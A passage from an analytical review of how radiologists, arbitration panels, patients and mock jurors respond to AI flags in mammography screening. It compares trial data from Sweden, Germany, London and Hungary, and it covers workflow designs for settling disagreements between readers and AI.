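The French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues gives this some support. Its second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. Readers who knew the marks came from AI dismissed seven of them, and readers who didn't know dismissed six. If distrust of software were the main cause, the readers who knew should have dismissed many more than the others, though 13 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

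Whether the Stockholm panel relied too little on AI or judged well depends on the cancer risk among the women it almost recalled. If it had recalled women flagged only by AI as often as women flagged by one radiologist, it would have recalled about 267 instead of 86. If 3.4% of the extra 181 women had cancer, the same share as among women recalled after one radiologist's flag, the panel would have found about six more cancers. If none of them had cancer, the panel was right not to recall them.

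Only follow-up can show which is closer to the truth. The panel sent home 1,800 women flagged only by the AI without further tests, and any cancers among them would have surfaced later, either between screens or at the next one. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, 3.9% of the women whose AI flags the arbitrators overruled turned out to have cancer, and the AI had marked the right place in about half of those cases. If the same rates held in Stockholm, roughly 70 of the women would have had cancer, and the AI would have marked the right place in about 33 of them. The true numbers are probably lower, because two radiologists rather than one had cleared these women, and because Swedish women return for screening after two years rather than three.

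The researchers planned a follow-up at 23 months to look for these cases. The last women had their mammograms in June 2022, but the follow-up results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

Some of the 19 cancers that the panel did accept were small. AuntMinnie describes two of them. One woman, aged 55, had a 9 mm invasive tumour, cancer in a lymph node and an AI score of 73. The other, aged 49, had a 6 mm invasive tumour and an AI score of 54, barely above the threshold. The AI had marked the right place in all 19 cases, a better record than in London. This is partly a selection effect, because a panel will rarely recall a woman for a wrongly placed mark.

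### Too much trust in colleagues

In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel also recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not. Eighteen of them had cancer, which a service that always followed the AI would have missed.

The other 605 women had no cancer, and they made up more than half of the trial's needless recalls. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, the panel could see the disagreement. It still recalled 57% of these women, and 97.5% of those recalled had no cancer. The problem may therefore be more that panels trust two colleagues too much than that they trust AI too little. Following the AI's assessment in all 623 cases would have spared about 34 women a needless recall for every cancer missed. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on values, and screening programmes have not usually accepted it readily.

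One explanation for under-reliance should have weakened after the trial. In 2023 the service replaced one of the two radiologists reading each examination with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, so an AI-only flag now means that one radiologist saw nothing, rather than two. After the change, readers and AI flagged more examinations, panels recalled fewer women, and the detection rate rose. Other changes could have contributed to these before-and-after differences, but the pattern matches the trial's prediction for one radiologist plus AI.

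### Panels that recalled more

A German study used AI as a third reader in much the same way, and its panels were far less strict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* covers 15,356 examinations. Two radiologists alone would have sent 1,403 to a consensus meeting, recalled 689 women and found 105 cancers. With the AI added, the totals were 2,264, 838 and 115. The difference between the two sets of numbers gives the fate of the AI-only flags:

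| | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only flags | 1,886 | 861 |
| AI-only flags per 1,000 women screened | 34 | 56 |
| Share recalled | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| Cancers found | 19 | 10 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22% | 6.7% |
| Share of flags ending in a diagnosis | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women screened | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Extra needless recalls per 1,000 women screened | 1.2 | 9.1 |

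The German panels recalled women flagged only by AI almost four times as often as the Stockholm panel did, but the flagged women in Germany were hardly more likely to be diagnosed with cancer. This seems to favour the Stockholm panel's judgement, although the German AI flagged more women, so its average flag was probably weaker evidence. The German panels also found more extra cancers per woman screened.

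There were about 26 needless recalls for each of those additional cancers. When the Stockholm panel acted on a flag from a single radiologist, it accepted 28 needless recalls per cancer. This suggests that the panel could have recalled more women on the basis of an AI flag without exceeding the rate of needless recalls it already accepted for a radiologist's flag. The comparison is modest evidence that the panel relied too little on the AI, since it rests on only ten German cancers and the two services differ in their patients and in how often the AI flagged them.

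In Hungary, the AI checked examinations after ordinary double reading, and those it flagged went to a further arbitration review. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot at one centre, a pilot at several centres, and then a full rollout. Over the three phases, the extra review added between 0.7 and 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women, at least twice the gain in Stockholm. A review devoted to AI flags may be better at catching cancers than a general consensus discussion. The gain also depends on how many cancers the first two readers miss, so it depends as much on the original service as on the people reviewing the flags. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, a company that develops mammography AI.

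Another way to investigate a high AI score is to give the woman a more sensitive test. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial, did this with MRI, using a different AI tool. It offered places to women whose mammograms readers had judged negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, as described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The trial left some of these women without the extra scan so that the researchers could compare the two groups later.

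Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that women who had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth of that in the other group. Readers had therefore cleared some women who had, or would soon have, a cancer that mattered, and the AI helped to identify them. But the cancers showed up on MRI, and a consensus panel looking again at the same mammograms might have seen nothing. Dismissing the AI's score would then have been reasonable, given the poor evidence.

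### Germany's safety net

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, recorded the responses of individual readers rather than panels. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose case by case whether to use an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara.

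The AI classified an examination only when its confidence was high. It tagged just over half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a safety net showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The safety net is a form of sequential reading in which radiologists take a second look only when they and the AI disagree.

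| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | – |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts, and half of those they accepted did not lead to a recall. Of all alerts, 24% led to a recall and 9.1% to a cancer diagnosis. In Stockholm, by comparison, 4.6% of AI-only flags led to a recall and 1.0% to a cancer diagnosis.

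German radiologists weren't necessarily more trusting, because each alert they saw was much stronger evidence. The German AI showed fewer than nine alerts per 1,000 women, while the Stockholm AI raised 34 flags per 1,000 that no radiologist had raised. Some German alerts also concerned women whom the other radiologist had flagged, since the safety net checked each radiologist's reading separately. In both countries, people followed the AI more often when it was more likely to be right, so an override rate alone is a poor measure of trust.

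The researchers overstate their result when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one radiologist used the AI viewer, and the other may have flagged some of these cancers without it. The researchers also do not yet know what happened to the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected, so follow-up is needed to show whether these were sound decisions or missed opportunities.

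The researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6%, while recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The raw figures were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, with more recalls in the AI group. Some radiologists liked to read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switch to their usual software, which had better zoom functions, for the harder ones, so the researchers weighted the data to compare similar readers on similar cases. A check where AI should have made no difference found almost none, which is reassuring but doesn't replace random assignment.

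The safety-net alerts also cannot account for all of the estimated gain, even if every cancer found after an alert depended on the AI. One extra cancer per 1,000 women would be about 260 in the AI group, but only 204 were found after alerts. The rest of the gain must have come from something else or from chance, and chance alone could explain it, because the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 extra cancers per 1,000. More than half of the gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, and the benefit to women of finding it is less certain than that of finding invasive cancers early.

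### Interval cancers in MASAI

The Swedish trial MASAI assigned women at random, so its results aren't skewed by readers choosing when to use AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see the AI's marks.

Automation bias could easily occur under this arrangement, because a radiologist reading a low-scoring examination is reassured by the score and has no colleague to catch a mistake. If radiologists searched less carefully as a result, they should have missed cancers that then became apparent before the next screen.

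AI-supported screening does not seem to have missed many more cancers than ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the final analysis of about 106,000 women, found no more interval cancers in the AI group. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, according to HealthDay (2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

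With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from these counts gives a range from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. MASAI therefore makes a large net harm unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

The benefit of AI looks larger in the sensitivity figures than in the interval cancers. The sensitivity figures imply that readers found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screens with AI. Because the women were randomly divided into two equal groups, roughly the same number of cancers must have been growing in each. Most of the extra 65 were presumably cancers that would have been found at a later screen or would never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer one round early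 may well help the woman, but it raises sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers.

An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found changes in the same direction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so most of the extra recalls were of women with cancer.

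The same pattern was stronger in a population screening programme that gave readers AI support for both ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that readers found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.8 without, and recalled 6.1% of women with AI and 5.4% without. That is about three more cancers and seven more recalls per 1,000. Neither difference was statistically significant for ordinary mammograms alone. These figures don't measure how often readers went against the software or whether they were right to.

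### Good totals and hidden losses

A service can find more cancers with AI even if its readers miss some because of AI. The change in the total is a difference between two numbers:

change in cancers found = cancers found only because of the AI − cancers missed only because of the AI

In MASAI the net gain was about 76 cancers. The AI may have led readers to 76 additional cancers and made them miss none. But if it made them miss 5% of the 262 cancers they would have found anyway, the rough estimate derived earlier from Taib's experiment, then it made them miss 13 and led them to 89, for the same total. So MASAI's encouraging results can be right even though Taib's readers lost almost half of the cancers that the AI had missed. Taib's team examined only the cancers lost, in a test set built to make that number large, whereas a trial measures the cancers gained minus the cancers lost.

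Interval cancer counts don't settle the matter either, because they show only the net effect. The count rises by one when a reader dismisses a cancer because of a low score, and may fall by one when a prompt leads the reader to find a cancer. Different women are harmed and helped, so it would still be worth knowing how many cancers readers dismiss because of low scores, even if prompts help them find more.

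To see the second number, researchers have to look separately at the examinations that the AI considers harmless, and compare readers who saw that verdict with readers who didn't. PRAIM's published counts allow a crude version of this, because the AI scored every woman, including those whose radiologists used their ordinary software:

| Examinations the AI tagged normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
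|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Women biopsied | 0.053% | 0.080% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists who used the AI viewer found 20 cancers in these women. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, so the difference deserves attention but is not firmly established.

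If the "normal" tag caused the 16 missing cancers, that would be a clear example of automation bias inside a successful service, though the number is small compared with the 204 cancers that followed safety-net alerts. Radiologists also spent less time on examinations tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. But normal examinations should be quicker to read anyway, and nobody measured reading times in the group without AI.

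The rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. If the tag had reassured readers, they should have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to prevent needless recalls, but the raw counts don't show that either. The shortfall appears only after recall, in the number of biopsies.

The radiologists' switching between viewers could also explain the result. If a radiologist opened a "normal" examination in the AI viewer, noticed something worrying and changed to the usual software for a better look, a cancer would have been counted in the right-hand column instead of the left. The counts are also unadjusted for differences between readers and sites. A randomised trial such as MASAI could make the comparison properly by also running the AI on the control group's mammograms, then comparing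 the cancers found and missed among women with low AI scores in both groups.

Comparing the AI's reading with the radiologist's cannot reveal cancers that both missed. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines 18 interval cancers in American women who had previously had breast surgery or had a marker clip left in the breast after a biopsy. Radiologists had judged all 18 mammograms negative. The AI had given the mammogram a low score in eight cases, marked a different part of the breast in seven, and marked the cancer in only three. For most of these women, relying more on the AI would have led at best to a recall for the wrong spot, and relying on it less would have changed nothing.

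## What clinicians, patients and jurors say about overruling AI

Screening records show that a panel dismissed an AI flag, but not whether its members distrusted the software, feared a lawsuit or saw a harmless speck of calcium. To look for these reasons, researchers have asked radiologists, screened women and members of the public what they think of AI and of the people who overrule it.

### What readers want

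Nathaniel Hendrix of Harvard University and colleagues invited 150 American radiologists to take a survey, and 66 responded, according to Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*. The survey used a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in several features. Their choices show what they would give up to get a feature, which can't be learned by only asking whether they like it.

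The radiologists preferred sequential reading, in which they see the AI's marks only after finishing their own review. They also preferred a program that finds 94% of cancers and marks fewer than 25% of examinations. If that program marked 24% of examinations, American radiologists, who recall 10 to 12% of women, would have to overrule it on at least half of those examinations to keep their recall rate the same.

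British readers were less sure about when to see the AI's output. In *AI in breast screening mammography* (2022), de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues surveyed 87 of them in May 2020, about a tenth of the country's screening readers. Just over half thought the specialist should not see the AI's opinion, but about half also thought first and second readers should have access to it. More (68%) supported showing it to the third reader or arbitration panel.

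*Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 radiologists in one Singapore department and found the opposite order of preference to that of the British readers. Fourteen would give the AI to the first reader, 12 to the second and only six to the arbitration panel. The wording may explain much of the difference. The Singapore radiologists were asked about AI as a companion to the reader, while the British readers had also considered it as a replacement for one reader. In that arrangement, an arbitrator has to know what the AI found.

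Nine of the 17 participants said human judgement should come first when a radiologist and the AI disagree, and eight wanted radiologists to discuss the case.

Radiologists describe different reactions to AI-only flags. In interviews with ten radiologists in Singapore, one said that when the AI flagged a case that had seemed normal, "I feel obliged to investigate more." Another complained of marks in one view that had no match in the other. In a survey comment, a Swedish radiologist found it "annoying" to keep going back to benign findings. There appear to be no published interviews with consensus panels about how they treat AI-only flags, though their answers would matter most.

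The nearest substitute is the questionnaire that 21 of the London readers filled in after arbitrating for Warren and colleagues. Sixteen rated their trust in the AI at one of the two lowest of five levels. Twelve thought it unreliable because it overcalled calcifications, and 12 thought it unreliable when there were earlier images. Both complaints are fair, since benign calcifications were also a common false alarm in the UCLA study and the London program did not analyse earlier mammograms. But these readers also dismissed some flags where the AI had marked the cancer, and their general complaints don't show whether they examined those marks closely or discounted them because of the program's reputation.

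### Stated trust and actual reading

In late 2021, 47 of the 105 members of the Swedish breast radiologists' society answered a survey on AI. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) report in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* that 25 of the 47 would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Thirty-one thought they were competent to judge whether an assessment was correct. In their comments, respondents saw overconfidence as a risk mainly for inexperienced colleagues.

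The experiments support only part of that. Very experienced readers resisted suggestions that were too high, but long experience did not protect Taib's readers when the AI left a cancer unmarked. People can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and almost half of the Swedish respondents had never used AI in breast radiology, so they were predicting how they would behave.

The 17 survey respondents in Singapore seem to be the same people who read 500 mammograms in the earlier experiment there, so their opinions can be compared with their readings. Twelve of them rated the AI's diagnostic ability below that of human radiologists. Yet the residents, who made up 13 of the 17, found more cancers with the AI's help. People evidently still use the AI's advice when they report low trust in it.

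Surveys like these are decent evidence of what radiologists will agree to install and what will annoy them, but poor evidence of how often they will follow a wrong prompt.

### What women expect when the two disagree

Most surveys of women ask who should read the mammogram rather than who should prevail in a disagreement. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking the second question in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*. They offered a questionnaire to all women attending screening at a Texas hospital over about six months, and 518 of 3,495 completed it.

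| Situation | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports an abnormality | Wants a radiologist to review it | 88.9% |
| Radiologist reports an abnormality | Wants AI to review it | 51.3% |
| Radiologist says abnormal, AI says normal | Would book further tests | 94.2% |
| AI says abnormal, radiologist says normal | Would book further tests | 92.6% |

(The last two rows combine "probably" and "definitely".)

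The Texas women wanted a person to check the AI much more than they wanted the AI to check a person. But when the two disagreed, nearly all of the women would have gone for tests, whichever one had flagged a problem. The Stockholm panel, by contrast, sent home more than 95% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Some of the Texas women might have answered differently if they had known that about one in 100 of the panel's AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis.

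Many patients in other surveys also want a human reader. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 66% of about 1,500 patients at a clinic for breast symptoms would prefer a radiologist to report their mammogram even if an AI tool were more accurate. Opinion varies by country. Swedish women strongly supported even fully autonomous AI decisions, according to *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, while most of the women interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted radiologists to read without any AI assistance.

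Many of these opinions are probably not firm. In an American survey of more than 3,500 patients, 43% to 51% were neutral, depending on the question, according to Radiology Business' *Most women have yet to form an opinion about breast imaging AI*.

In a randomised survey in Milan, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave each of 600 women one of four imaginary mammogram reports (EMJ, *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*). Each report gave the radiologist's opinion, either alone, with an AI result that agreed, with one that disagreed, or with one that disagreed and a note explaining the disagreement. Without the note, disagreement lowered trust in the radiologist from 90 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The share of women who would seek a second opinion rose from 9% to 50%, and the share who would consider legal action rose from 39% to 61%. The note removed much of the effect. For example,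 58% of women were anxious without the note, compared with 25% with it.

It is odd that 39% of women would consider suing before any disagreement comes up, and the question must measure something much looser than an intention to sue. The rise from that baseline is still informative because each woman was randomly assigned the report she read.

### Mock jurors and the missed finding

Researchers at Brown University have tested how the public judges a radiologist who missed something. Neither of their cases involved the breast. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for 652 people who read about a missed brain bleed and 682 who read about a missed lung cancer. Each person saw one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

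| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told that 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who overruled a correct AI flag did worse with jurors than those who used no AI, by 17 points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI had also missed the finding, it made no significant difference unless the jurors heard how rarely the AI misses findings.

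Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI is "magic". Jurors can blame the radiologist without believing that, because if a program found the lesion, that is some evidence it was visible. But a single case doesn't show them how many false alarms the radiologist had correctly dismissed that week. An error rate gives them part of that information.

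The lung case, in which error rates helped the radiologist less, is the better guide to mammography because the harm in both comes from a delayed cancer diagnosis. But a lawyer defending a breast radiologist could quote a much higher rate than 50%, since about 99% of the AI-only flags in Stockholm did not end in a cancer diagnosis. Nobody seems to have tested that figure on jurors. The participants also judged from a short written case, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial.

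The order of reading also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI output, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The same case was used in earlier research, where 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Reading first without AI therefore seems to cancel the extra blame for missing what AI flagged, at least in this written case.

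That gives American radiologists a legal reason to want the arrangement Hendrix's respondents already preferred, though it may not be the most accurate one. Barinov's ultrasound radiologists gained less from good advice when they had already recorded an opinion, so a workflow that protects the radiologist in court could leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

### A reason to recall on every flag

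Suppose an American radiologist thinks an AI flag is false. Recalling the woman anyway means extra tests and worry for her, but little legal risk for the radiologist. Dismissing the flag carries a small chance of missing a cancer that the software is on record as having flagged. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would recall every flagged woman. At UCLA, that policy would have raised the recall rate from 7.2% to at least 14.0%, the share of women flagged at the AI's stricter setting.

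The same experiments suggest a less obvious danger, that fear of liability could cause omission errors as well as needless recalls. Jurors were most lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed and they knew it seldom missed one. A radiologist with a faint suspicion that the AI doesn't share could therefore let it go, because agreeing with the software is the safest course legally whether or not it flags something.

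An experiment on treatment advice had a similar result. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for having accepted the AI's advice, according to *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

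It is much less clear whether such incentives change how radiologists read. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. They believed that the AI results would be saved in one session and not in another. The five radiologists in the analysis followed false "abnormal" results in 86.0% of readings when they expected the results to be saved and 80.5% when they didn't.

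With eight such X-rays and five readers, that gap is about two readings out of 40, so the reported p-value of 0.03 seems surprisingly low. For cancers that the AI called normal, the gap was also in the expected direction but not significant. Still, nobody in the experiment could be sued, so real records might have a stronger effect.

The Stockholm panel recalled under 5% of the women flagged only by AI, so it shows no sign of recalling on every flag. Its members worked under different rules from an American radiologist reading alone. Sweden has no malpractice juries, injured patients usually claim from a no-fault insurance scheme, and two radiologists decide together. But German panels don't face juries either, and they recalled 17% of the women flagged only by AI, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

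Swedish radiologists share this worry. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) reports on the same 47 people. One respondent raised the case of a doctor who dismisses an AI finding that turns out to be cancer, and wrote that with so many findings, radiologists would be in that position "all the time". Thirty-one of the 47 held the radiologist largely responsible when AI assists human readers, but only six did when AI reads alone.

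The Texas women spread the blame more widely. If AI missed a cancer, 58% would hold everyone involved accountable and 15% would hold the manufacturer accountable. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, doubts that manufacturers will pay. He told AJMC (2026) that software companies will probably be better placed "to immunize themselves from liability".

### What to keep in the record

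Radiologists had this argument about CAD too. AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* reports a survey in which 81% of mammographers worried that archived CAD results would lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. One speaker in the article still advised saving the marks and the software version, because a court might otherwise judge an old case by what newer software can find.

A saved mark can also help the defence. In AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save*, a speaker named Freedman points out that the record may show that the software also missed the cancer or marked a different spot. For some of the women whose cancers the London arbitrators dismissed, the AI had marked only the wrong places. A note saying only that "AI flagged this examination" would make those readers look careless, but the saved marks would largely clear them. If the AI had marked the cancer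 itself, the saved marks would count against the reader. Freedman advises having a written policy and following it every time, because keeping only some marks looks bad.

Practice still varies. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, report that some institutions keep AI findings permanently in the image archive, and that some radiologists now write in their reports why they disagree with a false positive. Parikh and Lexa regard writing these explanations as low-value work that slows radiologists down and causes resentment. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards, in *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, require that AI add no extra burden. The European Society of Breast Imaging's guidance lets radiologists overrule AI without giving a reason in the report.

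The burden of writing a reason for each dismissal depends on the AI's threshold. The Stockholm panel dismissed 1,800 AI-only flags in about 14 months. At a minute each, the reasons would have taken 30 hours to write, which a busy service could probably manage. At UCLA's looser setting, the AI alone flagged at least 346 women in every 1,000, and writing a reason for each dismissal would not be feasible.

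Radiologists at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology raised a different objection, that someone might use a recorded disagreement against them. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, replied in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the software, he said, "then you have an AI problem". That is a good reason for a service to keep disagreement logs, but it doesn't address the objection, because a lawsuit is about a single case. A short note of the reason, written at the time, would at least show that the radiologist had looked at the marked area. None of these mock-juror experiments tested whether such a note would sway jurors.

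## Ways of organising a screening workflow to settle disagreements

Consider two women whose mammograms show cancer. Alice has a small tumour that the AI flags but both readers would pass. Hannah has a faint distortion that one of the two readers would notice, while the AI gives her examination a low score. Under ordinary double reading, Alice goes home undiagnosed and arbitrators decide whether to recall Hannah. Adding AI changes who decides about each of them:

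| Design | Alice (only the AI flags the cancer) | Hannah (only one reader notices it) | Human readings per 1,000 women, before arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, no AI | Missed | Arbitrators decide | 2,000 |
| Concurrent aid for both readers | Either reader can act on the prompt or dismiss it | The reader may drop the suspicion for lack of a prompt | 2,000 |
| AI replaces one reader | Arbitrators decide | Arbitrators decide, if the reader who would notice is the one who stays | 1,000 |
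| Triage to one or two readers | Two readers decide, knowing the high score | One reader decides, knowing the low score | 1,100 |
| Safety net after double reading | Reviewers decide | Arbitrators decide | 2,000, plus reviews |
| AI decides alone when confident | Recalled without a reading if the score is very high | Missed if the score is very low | Depends on the thresholds |

(The triage row assumes that one examination in ten goes to two readers.)

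### Who can overrule whom

When AI is used as a concurrent aid, the readers make the final decision. Alice gets two chances, because either reader may act on the prompt. But both readers see the same output, so their mistakes become more alike. If one reader dismisses Hannah's distortion because the AI did not mark it, the other reader, looking at the same unmarked image, is unlikely to correct the mistake. The design also does not reduce the number of readings.

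When the AI replaces a reader, the remaining reader can work without seeing its output, which keeps automation bias out of the first reading. The bias can still enter at arbitration, where someone has to consider whether the AI flagged the case. Arbitrators can overrule both the reader and the AI, and in Stockholm and London they dismissed most AI-only flags, so the flag on Alice's mammogram has only a modest chance of being upheld. Hannah's case will be discussed only if the rota happens to keep the reader who would have noticed her distortion, because otherwise no disagreement arises.

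Replacing the second reader with AI saves less work than it appears to, because more examinations go to arbitration. In the 2023 comparison by Sharma and colleagues, arbitration rose from 33 to 123 examinations per 1,000. Total work would fall by 45% if arbitration took no longer than an ordinary reading, but by only 21% if two people each spent three times that long on every arbitrated case.

Triage works well for Alice, because her high score means that two readers examine her images and know where to look. Hannah fares worse under triage than under any other design that keeps a human reader. Only one reader examines her images, that reader sees a reassuring score, and no colleague checks a decision to send her home. The Swedish MASAI trial, which used triage, found more cancers overall without an increase in interval cancers, so any cancers missed this way were fewer than the extra cancers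 found.

A safety net protects Hannah best, because the AI can add a review but cannot stop a recall. Readers also look at Alice's images again, knowing that the AI flagged them. Ng and colleagues used this arrangement in Hungary, with the AI as an extra reader after standard double reading. The drawback is the added reviews. Readers who know about the safety net might also search less carefully, as people did in one eye-tracking experiment before CAD prompts appeared, although the extra review would catch some of what they missed.

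If the AI decides alone, no radiologist can dismiss Alice's flag or notice Hannah's distortion. Removing the reader prevents automation bias, but it also removes the good judgement a reader might bring. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study from March 2026 that tested the low-risk half of this design. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and the AI cleared the rest. The detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly as much. All the extra cancers must have come from the third that radiologists read, and any cancers among the other women would surface only later.

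American services have fewer of these options because one radiologist usually reads alone, with no arbitrator to settle disagreements. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) lists single reading, annual screening and the wide use of tomosynthesis among the reasons to study AI separately in American practice. A safety net there would require either a warning that the same radiologist reviews or a second reader, whom the service doesn't normally employ.

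### Routing by two thresholds

Several research groups have tried to get the benefits of automation by letting the AI decide only the examinations it classifies with high confidence and sending the rest to human readers.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call their version *decision referral*. It works in four steps:

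1. The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the radiologist receives a normal report already filled in.
3. If the score is higher, the radiologist reads the examination without seeing the AI's opinion.
4. If the score is above an upper threshold and the radiologist assigns a BI-RADS category below 3, a warning appears.

The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of German mammograms and tested them on others. In the main version, the lower threshold let about 3% of cancers through as normal, and the upper one caught about 2% of healthy women. These are the results for two screening sites whose images the AI had never seen:

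| Arrangement | Cleared as normal by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, set to save more work | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, set to find more cancers | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the combination beat both because the AI did better than radiologists on the examinations it classified with high confidence. The last two rows show that, depending on the thresholds chosen, the same program can save nearly three-quarters of a radiologist's readings and find slightly fewer cancers, or save fewer readings and find many more cancers but with more false alarms.

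Double reading had found every cancer in the test set, so the safety net's benefit could be measured only on cancers that one reader had missed and the other had caught. The data also can't show what would happen to interval cancers.

A bigger problem is that Leibig and colleagues had no radiologists respond to the AI, and instead assumed they would accept every prefilled report and warning, right or wrong. They describe the result as the best possible outcome for cases where the AI is correct, and note that radiologists could improve on it by catching the AI's mistakes.

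A rough calculation suggests that the benefit depends heavily on radiologists accepting the warnings. If radiologists would have found two-thirds of the 3% of cancers that the AI clears, clearing them lowers sensitivity by two percentage points. Since the net gain was 2.6 points, the safety net must have added about 4.6. If radiologists accepted fewer than about 43% of the correct warnings, they would find fewer cancers than without AI.

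Radiologists rejected many of the safety-net warnings in the later German study by Eisemann and colleagues, which used software from the same company. Follow-up of the women whose warnings were rejected would show how many of those warnings were correct.

### Learning when to defer

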